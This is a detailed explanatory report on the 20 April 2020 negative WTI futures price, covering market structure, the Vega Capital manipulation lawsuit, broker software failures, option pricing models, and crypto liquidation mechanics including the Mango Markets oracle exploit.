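The trading day began on Sunday evening. Prices drifted down overnight and through the morning, and then the fall gathered speed.

| Eastern Time | May contract |
|---|---|
| Sunday 19 April, 6:00 p.m. | Opens at $17.73 |
| Monday 20 April, about noon | The fall speeds up |
| Shortly before 1:00 p.m. | Circuit breakers start to trip |
| 2:08 p.m. | Crosses zero |
| 2:28 p.m. | −$39.55 |
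| 2:29 p.m. | −$40.32, the low |
| 2:30 p.m. | Settlement window closes; settles at −$37.63 |
| 8:04 p.m. | Trades above zero again |
| Tuesday 21 April, close | Settles at $10.01 |

Between 2:08 and 2:28 p.m. the price fell by almost $2 a minute, and few contracts changed hands. Of the 58,693 May contracts that traded outright on Monday (as single purchases or sales, not spreads or TAS), 50,672 traded before 2:00, while the price was still positive. The other 8,021 traded during and after the collapse. More than 220,000 June contracts traded after 2:00.

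CFTC staff rebuilt the order book, the list of unmatched offers to buy and sell, and found that it had been emptying for a week. Some thinning is normal as traders move to the next month's contract. In the table, which compares three days, an update is any new, changed or cancelled order.

| | 13 April | 17 April | 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the May order book, 2:28 to 2:30 p.m. | 47,554 | 22,077 | 1,157 |
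| Updates to the May–June spread order book, 2:28 to 2:30 p.m. | 17,645 | 10,193 | 294 |
| Spreads waiting at the best bid, average | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Spreads waiting at the best offer, average | 15 | 10 | 3 |

The May–June spread was the instrument that determined the settlement price, and on 20 April hardly anyone was quoting it.

NYMEX's circuit breakers paused a contract for two minutes whenever its price moved 15% within a rolling hour. They tripped more than 30 times in the May contract and more than ten times in the May–June spread. A pause can help when there are buyers who need time to notice a low price. Here the natural buyers were firms with spare storage at Cushing, and a two-minute pause could not increase their number. A breaker that trips in the active month halts all WTI futures, but in any other month it halts only that month. June was the active month, so the rest of the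 oil market kept trading when the May contract was paused.

CME Group, which owns NYMEX, issued notices about handling negative prices on 3, 8, 13 and 15 April, and on the 20th it warned members before the price reached zero. Some brokerage and pricing software still could not handle the price when it reached that point.

### Holders who had to sell

Over the previous year, the average open interest in an expiring WTI contract had peaked at around 430,000 contracts. Open interest in the May contract reached 634,727 on 2 April. By the start of trading on 20 April it had fallen to 108,593, still 69% above the average for that stage. Those contracts represented 108.6 million barrels, while the tanks at Cushing can hold a total of about 76 million. Such an excess is harmless as long as holders can find someone to take over their contracts.

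Closing long positions had become harder because most of the firms that could take delivery of the oil had left the market. Producers and merchants normally hold about 52% of large traders' long positions on the second-to-last trading day. On 20 April they held under 15%. A mixed group that the CFTC calls "other reportable" traders held 28%, twice its usual share. Small traders, with fewer than 350 contracts each, held 15% of all long positions but only 3% of the shorts. CFTC staff calculated that holders of about 54% of the long open interest had to exit or roll their positions before expiry.

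Traders closed their positions, and open interest fell by about 95,000 contracts in one day, more than double the usual drop. Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, calculated that the 13,044 contracts still open that evening were 2.06% of the contract's peak open interest, the smallest share among 198 expiries, for which the median was 5.55%. When trading ended on Tuesday, 2,427 contracts remained open, slightly fewer than usual.

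Funds that track commodity indexes had mostly rolled into June earlier in the month, but Bank of China's customers had not. The bank sold a product called Yuan You Bao, which let individuals bet on the oil price, and hedged by holding NYMEX futures. Bates White's *Retail Investors Hit By Oil Price Drop May Turn To The Courts*, a commentary from an economic consulting firm, notes that these customers usually understood little about futures, and that the product rolled at the very end of a contract's life. This caused no trouble in normal markets, but in April 2020 it left the bank holding a large long position after most other financial investors had gone. Estimates put the customers' losses above $1 billion.

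According to the oil-derivatives specialist Ilia Bouchouev, whose account Zimbidis and Sircar relay, the bank had to sell by TAS on the 20th. When it could not find enough TAS buyers, the remaining orders went into the ordinary market near the end of the session. The sales were forced because the product's terms fixed the day and its customers could not decide to wait for a better price.

### The case for demand and storage

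The price of oil had been falling for months for reasons unrelated to settlement. WTI cost $61.18 a barrel on 2 January and $28.70 on 16 March, as the pandemic shut factories and grounded aircraft. In early March the OPEC countries and their allies, including Russia, failed to renew a deal to limit production. In April they agreed a record cut of 9.7 million barrels a day, but it took effect only on 1 May, and until then supply continued to exceed demand.

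As the surplus went into storage, the amount of oil held on ships worldwide rose by almost 69 million barrels in the first three weeks of April, to about 127 million. The tanks at Cushing went from about half full in mid-March to 76% full on 17 April. *Black to Negative* describes how a shortage of storage can make a futures price collapse. Storing another barrel costs little while tanks have room, but the cost rises suddenly and steeply as they approach capacity. Someone who must accept oil and cannot store it will pay to be rid of the obligation, so the price can fall below zero.

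The tanks at Cushing were not full, although *Black to Negative* assumed they were. Berkovitz noted that Cushing had about 16 million barrels of unused capacity, and that it had generally held more than 60 million barrels between December 2015 and June 2017 without any trouble in the contract. The best reply is that the unused space may already have been leased, and so unavailable to buyers who needed storage. Press reports in the days around 20 April described most or all of it as leased, and the CFTC staff relied on those reports, but nobody has published a count of what was available that day.

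Other oil prices support this explanation. Western Canadian Select, a heavy grade that sells at a discount to WTI, was already below zero early on the 20th, according to *Inside the Biggest Oil Meltdown in History*, which quotes a warning from the premier of Alberta. The June WTI contract did not expire for another month, so traders did not have to close their positions in it that week. It still fell from $25.03 on Friday to $20.43 on Monday and, according to CFTC staff, $11.57 on Tuesday. An accident at 2:28 on Monday would not by itself explain the further 43% fall the next day.

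The size of Monday's price is much harder to explain by a shortage of storage. At Monday's settlement prices, a firm with an empty tank at Cushing could have bought a May contract, collected $37,630 for accepting the oil, and sold a June contract to deliver the same oil a month later for $20,430. Before costs, it would have earned $58,060 for storing 1,000 barrels for a month. On Tuesday the May–June spread settled at minus $1.56, so the same trade would have earned $1,560, though Cushing's tanks had not emptied overnight. If storage had really been worth $58 a barrel, one would also expect deliveries to have run into unusual difficulty on the last day, but Berkovitz observed that they did not.

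The rebound was less steady than the two settlement prices suggest. After climbing above zero on Monday evening, the May contract fell below it again when European markets opened, and stayed negative or close to it until the US morning. This suggests that a barrel for May delivery was worth very little, but not that it was worth minus $38.

Negative prices also occurred mostly in one contract. Every later WTI month settled above zero, and so did Brent, the North Sea benchmark. Two American indexes of high-sulphur crude, which Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq use to price exports, also went negative on the 20th. But they follow WTI so closely that they may only have reflected the futures price, which makes them weak evidence about the physical market.

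### Selling at a price nobody knew

TAS explains the timing better. On 20 April, traders exchanged 51,867 May contracts through ordinary TAS orders, almost as many as they traded outright. May TAS had 269 accounts trading an average of 27 contracts at a time, compared with 1,911 accounts averaging 1.5 in the outright market.

On average that day, the best TAS offers totaled 10,402 contracts and the best bids 1,169. In an ordinary market, sellers in that position lower their price until buyers appear, but a TAS seller could offer a discount of at most ten cents a barrel. Between 2:08 and 2:28, the price fell by that much about every three seconds.

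TAS prices hit the limit before the May contract reached zero. Across all WTI months, 11,568 contracts traded at the limit that day, compared with 164 in all of 2019. With the discount at its maximum, sellers who were still waiting could either hope for a buyer or sell in the ordinary market before it closed.

Dealers who had bought by TAS were also selling futures and spreads to offset their purchases, so both groups were selling the same contract on the same afternoon. This is de Boer's vertical supply curve. A circuit breaker could interrupt the selling, but no buyer could make the amount sold depend on price.

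The settlement rule also explains why the price fell below zero on Monday, the last day traders could use TAS. On Tuesday there was no TAS trading, open interest had shrunk by 88%, and the price recovered.

Zimbidis and Sircar offer a way to put numbers on forced selling. They divide traders into those who can handle delivery and those who cannot. Let L be the price the May contract would have if everyone could handle delivery, N the price of the next month's contract, and P the price the market actually shows. A long who cannot take delivery has to sell May at P and buy June at N to keep the same exposure, so being locked out costs her N − P. If a fraction ε of the open interest is in that position, after setting off shorts with the same problem, the price drops below L by ε(N − P). The lower P goes, the more being locked out costs, and the lower P goes again. On the last day, leaving out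 a month's interest, the loop ends at:

P = (L − εN) / (1 − ε)

The price can go negative even though L never does. If N is June's $20.43 and we guess that L is $10.01, the price at which May settled on Tuesday, the price falls below zero once ε exceeds 0.49. It reaches minus $37.63 when ε is 0.82, that is, when the net position of locked-out longs makes up 82% of all open contracts.

The CFTC's position data do not produce a price that low. At Monday's open, speculative and small traders held 59,163 long contracts and 40,111 short ones. If they are counted as the traders who could not take delivery, ε was about 0.18 and the formula gives a price of $7.79. But the CFTC's "commercial" category includes dealers that hold futures on behalf of clients. If every long except producers and merchants is counted as a forced seller, ε is about 0.51 and the price is minus 67 cents.

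A large caveat to these figures is that ε may have been far higher by two in the afternoon than at the open. Matched longs and shorts can close against each other early in the day, leaving the remaining longs as a growing share of open positions. The published data do not show whether this happened. Zimbidis and Sircar present their model as an explanation of how such a price can arise, and take L as given. They also mention Ma and Wang's 2021 game-theoretic model, in which three players' strategies alone can produce a negative oil price. Neither model is enough to determine the cause of the 20 April price, but the arithmetic suggests that forced exits on the scale visible that morning would bring the price to around zero, and that something pushed it much lower in the afternoon.

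The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because traders had used TAS in crude oil since 2001 without anything like this. Argus Media's *Nymex crude rises on eve of expiration* reported that the June contract, the next to expire, closed at $31.82 the day before its last day. Argus attributed the calm to better fundamentals and a different mix of traders in the contract. Both had changed at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but it does show that the same window could produce an ordinary price when the holders and the storage outlook were different.

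### Vega Capital London

Investigators from the US authorities and NYMEX examined the trading data to see who had moved the price. People familiar with their thinking told BloombergQuint that the investigators were shocked to find that a tiny firm, Vega Capital London, seemed to have had the biggest effect that afternoon. Nine independent traders affiliated with it, working from their homes in Essex, had made $660 million in a few hours. The lawsuit against them puts the gain at $632.8 million.

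The plaintiff is Mish International Monetary, a California dealer in rare coins and precious metals. At 1:42 p.m. Eastern Time it bought ten May contracts at $2.15, because its owner thought a price so close to zero limited his risk. It sold them 34 minutes later at about minus $7.10 and lost $92,490.

The alleged method resembles Optiver's. The traders bought May contracts by TAS and sold ordinary futures and spreads during the day, so a lower settlement price increased their profit. The evidence comes from Shah (2025), the federal judge's ruling that allowed *Mish International Monetary Inc. v. Vega Capital London, Ltd* to proceed as a class action.

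The plaintiff's expert is Craig Pirrong, the economist who counted the corners of 1867 to 1921. Using exchange data, he found that the defendants sold 11,633 May contracts through "aggressor" sales, which accept a buyer's existing bid instead of waiting for a buyer. He called a sale extremely aggressive if it was priced below the best bid and was for more contracts than buyers wanted at that bid, so that it filled bids at several prices. Such sales made up 73% of the defendants' outright volume in the May contract, compared with 14% for everybody else. The defendants' share of all aggressive selling rose to more than 63% between 2:08 and 2:30 p.m.

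One trader also messaged the others, "Just keep selling it every 5 points." Another wanted "to see negative WTI", and afterwards one asked the others not to tell anybody what had happened. Their broker, GH Financial, received alerts from its surveillance system and asked Vega's owner, Adrian Spires, to explain the strategy. He replied in part that the traders discussed their views on the market every day. At their depositions the individual traders refused to answer substantive questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. A US court may hold such silence against a party in a civil case, but Shah left that question for later.

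The defence has a serious case. The exchange was warning of negative prices that day, so selling early and buying at the close was an obvious bet, and the messages could come from people who were excited to be winning it. The defendants made no trades between 2:28 and 2:30, when someone banging the close would be expected to push hardest. They also argue that they were only conduits, because every contract they bought by TAS came from somebody who wanted to get out. Without them, those sellers would have had to use the ordinary market, and the price might have fallen further.

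The absence of trades in the window is weaker evidence than it seems, because the early sales earn the profit. Optiver kept trading inside the window to defend the price in case buyers returned, but on 20 April hardly any buyers returned before 2:30.

The conduit argument is central to the dispute. The defendants sold roughly what they bought, so their own trading added little to the total number of contracts that someone had to absorb, and their effect on the price depends on how they sold. Pirrong argues that an ordinary sale lowers the price by more than a TAS purchase raises it, because informed traders rarely use TAS and others therefore infer less from a TAS order. He adds that one-sided selling all day makes the price more sensitive to further sales. If he is right, a patient seller would have lowered the price less by selling the same contracts. Otherwise, the defendants profited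 from passing on selling pressure that already existed.

The two sides' statistical results conflict. Pirrong's model estimates how far sales moved the price in each 15-second interval and lets that effect vary during the day. Terrence Hendershott, the defendants' expert, ran the standard version, in which the effect stays constant, and found that the defendants' impact was "effectively indistinguishable from zero". A constant effect is a poor assumption for a day on which the order book nearly disappeared. But a model as flexible as Pirrong's can fit a wide range of data, and the defendants object that nobody had used it in a commodity manipulation case before.

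Even on Pirrong's figures, the defendants did not cause most of the fall before 2:16. He estimated that their trading had lowered the price by $8.51 when Mish bought at 1:42 and by $12.13 when it sold at 2:16. Without that trading, the price would have been about $10.66 at 1:42, close to Tuesday's settlement of $10.01, and about $5 at 2:16. The price would still have fallen by more than two-thirds from the open, and Mish would still have lost about $56,000 of its $92,490.

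According to the defendants, 97% of the losses that Pirrong calculates come from sales in the last six minutes or at the settlement price. Pirrong calls those minutes a flash crash, in which trading feeds on itself, and he found that order flow alone had little effect on prices during them. He argues that the defendants' earlier selling created the conditions for the crash. This is plausible but harder to prove than a measurable effect on prices.

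The defendants have argued from the start that the pandemic caused the price crash (Conley, *UK Trading Firm Says COVID-19 To Blame For Oil Price Crash*, 2020). A first ruling let claims against eight traders proceed and dropped Vega and several colleagues for the time being (Bloomberg Law, *Traders Who Made $500 Million on Oil Crash Lose Antitrust Ruling*, 2022). A second ruling in 2022 let most of the remaining claims continue, and the defendants are now Vega, Spires and ten traders. On 24 June 2025 Shah certified a class of everyone who sold May contracts to close a long position between 10:00 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Eastern Time. He wrote that the claim will fail if storage and falling demand substantially caused the decline.

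A court notice of 11 May 2026, which a member posted in the NexusFi traders' forum thread *Oil price negative*, gave class members until 30 July to opt out. Neither the court nor a jury had decided who was right, and the defendants denied everything. The notice also narrowed the class to exclude anyone who was a net seller of ten or more May contracts in the last hour and a net buyer of ten or more by TAS. Such a trader stood to gain from a low settlement price, as the defendants did.

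### The missing root cause

CFTC staff published an interim report on 23 November 2020. They wrote that oversupply, a shortage of storage, high open interest and a thin order book "coincided with" the negative price. In a footnote, they explained that they had not tried to identify the root cause or judge whether any trader had behaved improperly.

Berkovitz called the result "incomplete and inadequate". His sharpest objection was that fundamentals could not explain why the contract settled at minus $37.63 on the 20th and $10.01 on the 21st, since demand was no stronger and storage no easier to find on the second day. He wanted an analysis of the last 20 minutes and of why the futures price had diverged from the price of physical oil. He also called it a material omission to count the extraordinary number of TAS trades without examining how they affected the price. The CFTC had by then brought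 two enforcement cases over manipulation through TAS, one of them against Optiver.

The chairman, Heath Tarbert, defended the staff in a CFTC (2020) press release. He said the agency could not provide a more definitive analysis at that time, just as it could not confirm or deny reports of investigations. A regulator that may bring a case has reason not to publish its theory of who moved the price. But the staff had also warned that the word "interim" did not mean another report would follow, and none appears to have followed.

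The public still doesn't know how much of the trading was automated. The staff analysed about 500,000 futures transactions and 41 million observations of the order book, but they gave no figure for automated orders. Most of the trades took place on an electronic platform, but people can enter orders there by hand. The small average size of the outright trades, 1.5 contracts, is equally consistent with programs splitting large orders and with trading by individuals like Mish's owner. The ruling in the Vega case does not settle whether the defendants used software to place their orders. Their messages show people discussing when to sell and how much to keep "for late".

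## Software that assumed prices stay above zero

For 22 minutes on 20 April 2020, customers of Interactive Brokers, a large American online broker, could not sell their oil contracts because the firm's software did not recognise prices below zero. The terms of WTI futures set no floor at zero. Customers of two other brokers alleged the same fault. The episode is the best-documented case of software getting a contract rule wrong, because the exchange's warnings are public and the CFTC investigated what failed at Interactive Brokers.

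### Warnings from the exchange

CME Group prepared for negative prices in stages. On 3 April, in *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020), it announced that its data feed would start marking certain energy futures and options as eligible to trade below zero. For the time being, its platform would reject any order priced below zero with the message "Price must be greater than zero".

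On 8 April the clearing house, which guarantees trades and collects collateral (margin) against them, published a plan for changing its option pricing model (CME Clearing, 2020). It might change the model if any WTI contract month settled between $8 and $11 a barrel, and would change it if any settled below $8.

A week later, on 15 April, CME Clearing invited firms to test their own systems by entering orders and processing positions at negative prices in a copy of the clearing house's systems (*Testing Opportunities in CME's "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes*, 2020). It noted that some of its contracts, such as one on the difference between WTI and Brent, had long traded below zero. In *CME Globex Notices* (2020), CME Group promised to announce any change to the live system separately.

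The last warning came on 20 April, when CME told members that WTI futures had no lower limit and could trade below zero. According to a customer's complaint summarised in *Wang v. Ameritrade et al* (2020), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the warning came at 10:50 a.m. Central Time, a little over two hours before the price crossed zero. The complaint appears to confuse Central and Eastern Time when it gives the hour of the crossing, so the warning may have come an hour earlier.

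Firms therefore had 17 days' notice that negative prices were possible, but only five days, including a weekend, between the invitation to test and the event. A broker whose software rejected negative orders in early April was correctly copying the exchange's rule, and the software became wrong when that rule changed.

The option plan also had a weakness, because its thresholds depended on daily settlement prices and would give early warning only if the price fell gradually. The May contract fell below $11, $8 and zero in a single session. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020), published on Tuesday, announced that the new model would take over at the end of trading on Wednesday.

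### Why the usual option formula fails

The usual formula for options on futures is one that the economist Fischer Black published in 1976. Leaving interest aside, it gives the price of a call as:

C = F·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂), where d₁ = [ln(F/K) + v²/2]/v and d₂ = d₁ − v

F is the futures price, K is the strike, and v is the standard deviation of the change in the logarithm of the futures price up to expiry. The change in the logarithm is roughly the percentage change in the price. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

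Black's formula assumes that prices move in percentages, so a price can keep halving without ever reaching zero. The formula therefore uses the logarithm of F/K. CFTC staff noted that models of this type cannot produce a value when the price of the underlying is negative. A strike of zero also breaks the formula, because F/K would require dividing by zero.

CME switched to a model named after Louis Bachelier, a French mathematician who proposed it in 1900. It assumes that price changes in dollars follow a normal distribution, so the price can pass through zero as easily as through any other number:

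C = (F − K)·N(d) + s·n(d), where d = (F − K)/s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the price change up to expiry, in dollars, and n(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d.

Suppose the future trades at minus $5, the strike is zero and s is $10. Then d is −0.5, N(d) is 0.3085 and n(d) is 0.3521. The call is worth −5 × 0.3085 + 10 × 0.3521, or about $1.98. It has a 31% chance of paying out, because the price must rise by more than $5 before expiry, and the average payout is then about $6.41.

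At ordinary prices the two formulas give nearly the same result. With the future and the strike both at $40 and s at $10 (v = 0.25), Bachelier's gives $3.99 and Black's $3.98. They differ on a put with a strike of zero, which is the right to sell a barrel for nothing. Black's formula values this put at zero whatever the futures price. With s still at $10, Bachelier's values it at less than a hundredth of a cent when the future is at $40, but at 83 cents when the future is at $10. So Black's assumption starts to matter while the price is still positive, when a program using it would report no error.

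Bachelier's model has the opposite fault, because it allows for the same dollar swings at $100 as at $10 unless someone updates s. CME Clearing announced in *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020) that from 31 August it would return to Black's formula and a related one for options that holders can exercise early. In 2026 CME Group changed the minimum volatility in one part of its crude oil margin model from a normal to a lognormal basis, to keep coverage more consistent relative to contract value. A percentage minimum keeps coverage in proportion as prices rise, but it shrinks in dollars as the price approaches zero.

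### What failed at Interactive Brokers

Interactive Brokers, like many firms, did not let customers hold the main NYMEX contract close to settlement. They could still hold two cash-settled contracts that copied its settlement price, the smaller E-mini on NYMEX and ICE's WTI contract. The CFTC found in its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2021) that the firm knew negative prices were possible and had begun testing the necessary changes, but had not put them into its live system. The failures occurred in four places.

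| Part of the system | Assumption behind it | Effect on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed | A negative oil price is an error | Customers did not see the negative prices properly |
| Order entry | An order's price is above zero | Customers could not place negative limit orders or sell their long positions |
| Account valuation | The feed supplies every valid price | The system overvalued accounts and did not liquidate those short of margin |
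| Margin for new ICE positions | A buyer cannot lose more than the contract's value | Customers could open more than three times as many contracts as usual |

Discarding implausible prices is normally a good safeguard, because one false price could trigger needless liquidations, but here the implausible price was real. Customers can normally protect themselves by watching the price and selling, and the broker by liquidating accounts that run short of funds. Both protections relied on the same feed, so they failed together. Some customers still managed to buy at negative prices, adding to positions they could not close.

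The margin fault took effect while the price was still positive. The firm normally required $8,462.50 to open a long position of one ICE contract, but its software capped the requirement at the contract's value. Once the price fell below about $8.46 a barrel, the cap applied and the requirement fell with the price, although the possible loss per barrel was no longer limited to the price. At $2 a barrel the software required only $2,000, so a customer with $8,462.50 could buy four contracts instead of one. By settlement each contract had lost $39,630, for a total of nearly $160,000.

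Interactive Brokers estimated its customers' losses at more than $82.57 million. It repaid that sum to 272 customers, about $304,000 each on average, to cover the price's fall from zero to minus $37.63. Customers qualified only if they had held their positions through settlement and had been logged in while prices were negative. The CFTC found that the firm had failed to supervise its business diligently. It ordered restitution of the same amount, which the firm had already paid, and a $1.75 million penalty, reduced because the firm had cooperated and repaired its systems. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. It told BNN Bloomberg (2021) that it had paid customers $102 million in all.

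Working software would have helped some of these customers, but probably not all. The repayment implies positions of about 2.2 million barrels, or 2,200 full-sized contracts. That is more than a quarter of the May contracts traded outright on NYMEX after 2:00 p.m. that day. If every customer had tried to sell, or the firm had liquidated their accounts automatically, the orders would have reached a market that already had too few buyers and would probably have lowered the price further. An individual customer who sold at minus $5 would still have saved more than $32 a barrel.

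### Claims against AMP and TD Ameritrade

Three customers of AMP Global Clearing, a futures broker in Chicago, sued it on behalf of all customers in the same situation. They alleged that they could not place orders at prices below zero or exit their positions, that AMP had not passed on CME's warnings, and that it had failed to liquidate their accounts promptly. Judge Franklin Valderrama of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed all six claims on 30 November 2021 in *Rees-Evans et al v. AMP Global Clearing, LLC et al* (2021).

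The customers had signed an agreement that made them responsible for managing their own risk and gave AMP the right, but not the duty, to liquidate their positions. AMP also relied on a clause about system failures. Valderrama held that the clause did not apply, because the customers complained that the platform's design did not allow for negative prices, not that there had been a failure or computer error. But they had not alleged that they tried AMP's 24-hour trading desk, which could have handled orders for them. Valderrama also saw no motive for fraud, since a broker has to cover losses that its customers cannot pay. He dismissed four claims permanently and gave the customers until 21 December to rewrite the two fraud claims, or the case would end.

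John Lindstrom, a customer of TD Ameritrade, had lost a similar case a year earlier. He had added $30,000 to his account that morning, and lost $66,390 on three contracts when the broker liquidated them at negative prices. Judge Virginia Kendall wrote that his best argument was the broker's failure to prepare its platform for orders at negative prices, but he had never tried to place one, so he could not show that the fault had harmed him. Investors who sue over a fault like this need evidence that they tried to trade and had no other way to do so, which is hard to collect in 22 minutes. Interactive Brokers' customers did better because their broker chose to compensate them.

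AMP Futures (2020) instead said that CME's circuit breaker had rejected some AMP customers' orders and that others had failed because there were no bids or offers. Both explanations are plausible because trading paused repeatedly that day and there were few buyers, but the platform could also have refused negative prices.

### What a test could have caught

Testing on past prices would not have revealed any of these faults. The WTI data contained no negative prices, so a program that rejected them would have passed a test on the contract's entire history.

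Prices had already fallen below zero in other markets. CFTC staff cited a European electricity market where this happened on a Sunday in May 2019, when renewable generation was high and demand was low. Two months earlier, natural gas near the Waha hub in west Texas had sold at negative prices because producers had more gas than the pipelines could carry. Electricity and gas differ from oil, but in both cases supply exceeded what buyers and the network could absorb, which was also the worry at Cushing in April 2020. Anyone who had checked which prices the contract's terms allowed, rather than which prices it had already reached, would have found the gap in the software.

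Entering one negative price in CME's test system would probably have exposed the first three faults at Interactive Brokers. But CME offered its main crude oil future and options on it for testing, while the firm's customers held the E-mini and a contract on a rival exchange. The firm would have had to apply the result to products it had not tested.

Testing for the margin fault was different. It meant lowering the price from $10 towards zero, opening a position at each step, and checking whether the required margin still covered the possible loss. Interactive Brokers found the fault only when it reviewed its trade records afterwards.

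Testing alone would not have been enough, because Interactive Brokers already knew its systems needed changing and ran out of time. Until the new code was ready, it could have stopped customers from holding the cash-settled contracts into their last days, as it already did with deliverable contracts. It adopted such a rule after the event and now prevents customers from opening new positions in cash-settled futures within five trading days of the last trading day.

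CFTC officials said the negative price had not surprised them, because they had been in regular contact with exchanges for weeks. In May 2020 CFTC staff told exchanges, brokers and clearing houses to prepare for negative prices in other commodities. The Moscow Exchange included half an hour of trading at negative prices in a test on its live system on 4 July, according to its *Spectra release final testing* (2020). Brokers had to request a place, so the test could reveal faults only at firms that chose to take part.

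AMP chose a cruder safeguard. In May 2020 it announced that it would try to close customers' long positions at the market price if crude oil traded at $10, and that customers must leave every energy contract, including cash-settled ones, five days before expiry. If the $10 rule works, customers will no longer be long when the price reaches zero, so it does not matter whether the software can handle negative prices. But the rule also forces them to sell at a level that AMP has published, and AMP warned that the price might not keep falling after it sold. This had happened on 21 April, when the June contract was trading at $9.09 as AMP wrote to its customers but settled back above $10.

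## Mark prices and automatic liquidation in crypto markets, 2022 to 2025

AMP's plan to sell its customers' oil at $10 was an emergency measure for one commodity, but crypto exchanges sell customers out at known prices every day, at any hour. Most trading on these exchanges is in contracts that never expire and so have no final settlement price. Instead, the exchange continuously values each position at a reference price, called the mark price, and closes any position whose losses have nearly used up its collateral. A faulty mark price can therefore force trades at any time, rather than doing damage once at expiry as a faulty settlement price does.

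### Contracts that never expire

*Agent-Based Simulation of a Perpetual Futures Market* (2025) traces perpetual futures to a 1993 proposal by the economist Robert Shiller, who wanted contracts on assets whose value is hard to measure directly. The crypto exchange BitMEX launched the first live perpetual in 2016. Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) puts trading in perpetuals on centralised exchanges at nearly $58.5 trillion in 2024, more than three times the trading in the coins themselves.

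A perpetual has no delivery date to pull its price towards the coin's, so exchanges use a funding payment. They compare the perpetual's price with an index price, which *A Unified Framework and Comparative Study of Decentralized Finance Derivatives Protocols* (2025) defines as a volume-weighted average of spot prices on several exchanges. Every hour or every eight hours, longs pay shorts if the perpetual is above the index, and shorts pay longs if it is below. At a funding rate of 0.05%, a $10,000 long pays $5 each time. A trader can collect that $5 by selling the perpetual and buying the coin, and enough such trades close the gap between the two prices.

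Perpetuals attract traders mainly because they require so little collateral. Some exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the collateral, compared with 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and buys 100 coins at $100, a position worth ten times her collateral. If the price falls to $90, she has lost everything. The exchange wants to close her position before that, so it requires her equity (her collateral plus her gains or minus her losses) to stay above a maintenance margin of, say, 1% of the position's value. For q coins bought at p₀ with collateral c and a maintenance fraction m, she breaches the requirement at mark price p when:

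c + q(p − p₀) < m·q·p, or p < (p₀ − c/q) / (1 − m)

In this case the threshold is 90/0.99, or $90.91. If the price falls below that, the exchange sells her coins, which is called a liquidation. If the coins sell for more than $90 on average, the exchange can add the surplus to an insurance fund. If the price drops straight to $88, she has lost $1,200, and the fund has to pay the missing $200.

When the insurance fund runs out, the exchange closes profitable positions against bankrupt traders' positions, at a price the bankrupt traders' collateral can cover. Huobi, another crypto exchange, introduced this practice, called auto-deleveraging (ADL), in 2015. A year later BitMEX began ranking profitable traders by profit multiplied by leverage and closing the highest-ranked positions first. Chitra found that exchanges with well over 95% of perpetuals trading now use that ranking. ADL passes losses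 to individual customers within seconds, whereas in traditional markets the members of a clearing house share them, usually through manual procedures and sometimes in court. ADL can badly hurt a trader who holds a coin and has sold the perpetual as a hedge, because the exchange closes the hedge and leaves her with the falling coin.

### How a $4 fall becomes a $16 fall

Suppose a small exchange uses the last trade on its own order book as its mark price. A coin trades at $100 everywhere. Four customers each bought perpetuals on 100 coins at $100, with different amounts of collateral. The exchange liquidates anyone whose equity falls below $2 a coin. Every 100 coins sold on this exchange lower its price by $4, and nobody buys in response. Then somebody carelessly sells 100 coins, and the mark price drops to $96.

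| Customer | Collateral | Liquidated below | Mark price at liquidation | Exchange's average sale price | Customer's loss | Left for the insurance fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $97 | $96 | $94 | $600 | $100 |
| B | $800 | $94 | $92 | $90 | $1,000 | $200 |
| C | $1,100 | $91 | $88 | $86 | $1,400 | $300 |
| D | $1,500 | $87 | $84 | none (ADL at $85) | $1,500 | $0 |

Selling A's coins lowers the price to $92, which triggers B's liquidation, and so on. If the insurance fund started with $600, it is empty after C. For D, the exchange picks a winning short who had sold at $100 and closes 100 coins of that position at $85, so D's $1,500 exactly pays the short's profit. The short gives up $1 a coin compared with the mark price and no longer has a position.

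A sale that moved the price by $4 has led to a $16 fall, and four customers have lost $3,900 of collateral while the coin was worth $100 on every other exchange. If the mark price had been an equal average of five exchanges, the careless sale would have lowered it to $99.20 and liquidated nobody. A trader with a large short position might sell those first 100 coins on purpose, paying only to move the price by $4 and benefiting from the full $16 fall.

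A bad price for collateral can also trigger liquidation. Suppose a customer has pledged 10,000 units of a dollar-pegged coin and must keep $7,000 of margin. If the exchange marks the coin at 65 cents, the collateral counts as $6,500 and the exchange liquidates the customer's positions, even if those positions have lost no money.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a decentralised finance (DeFi) platform, where programs on a blockchain took deposits, made loans and ran trading in perpetuals without a broker. It valued collateral through an oracle, and in October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used this to drain the platform's funds.

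He traded with himself in perpetuals on MNGO, Mango's own token, and the token's price rose. According to prosecutors, he then used the perpetuals as collateral to borrow about $110 million from Mango's users and never intended to repay it. *From Means to Medians* (2025), a paper on the design of reference prices, puts the withdrawal at more than $116 million and the amount he used to move the oracle at $10 million.

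The loss on resale normally limits how far a trader can profitably push up a price. Eisenberg avoided that loss by borrowing against the token at its peak price and abandoning the collateral. He also traded with himself, so one account's gains were the other's losses. The losing account could lose only the money in it, so the platform's depositors had to pay for the rest. His profit was limited to the amount they had deposited.

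*From Means to Medians* also describes the opposite attack, in which a manipulator pushes an oracle's price down to trigger other people's liquidations. It cites an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that DeFi platforms lost $403.2 million in 41 oracle manipulations in 2022. Mango's loss was more than a quarter of that total.

Eisenberg returned $67 million in a settlement with the organisation of token holders that governed Mango, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). He called his actions a "successful and legal trading strategy", a version of the "code is law" argument that anything the software permits is allowed. A New York jury rejected that argument in April 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction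 Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) saw a weakness in the wire fraud charge, which requires deception, because Eisenberg had dealt only with an algorithm and "didn't even lie to the machine".

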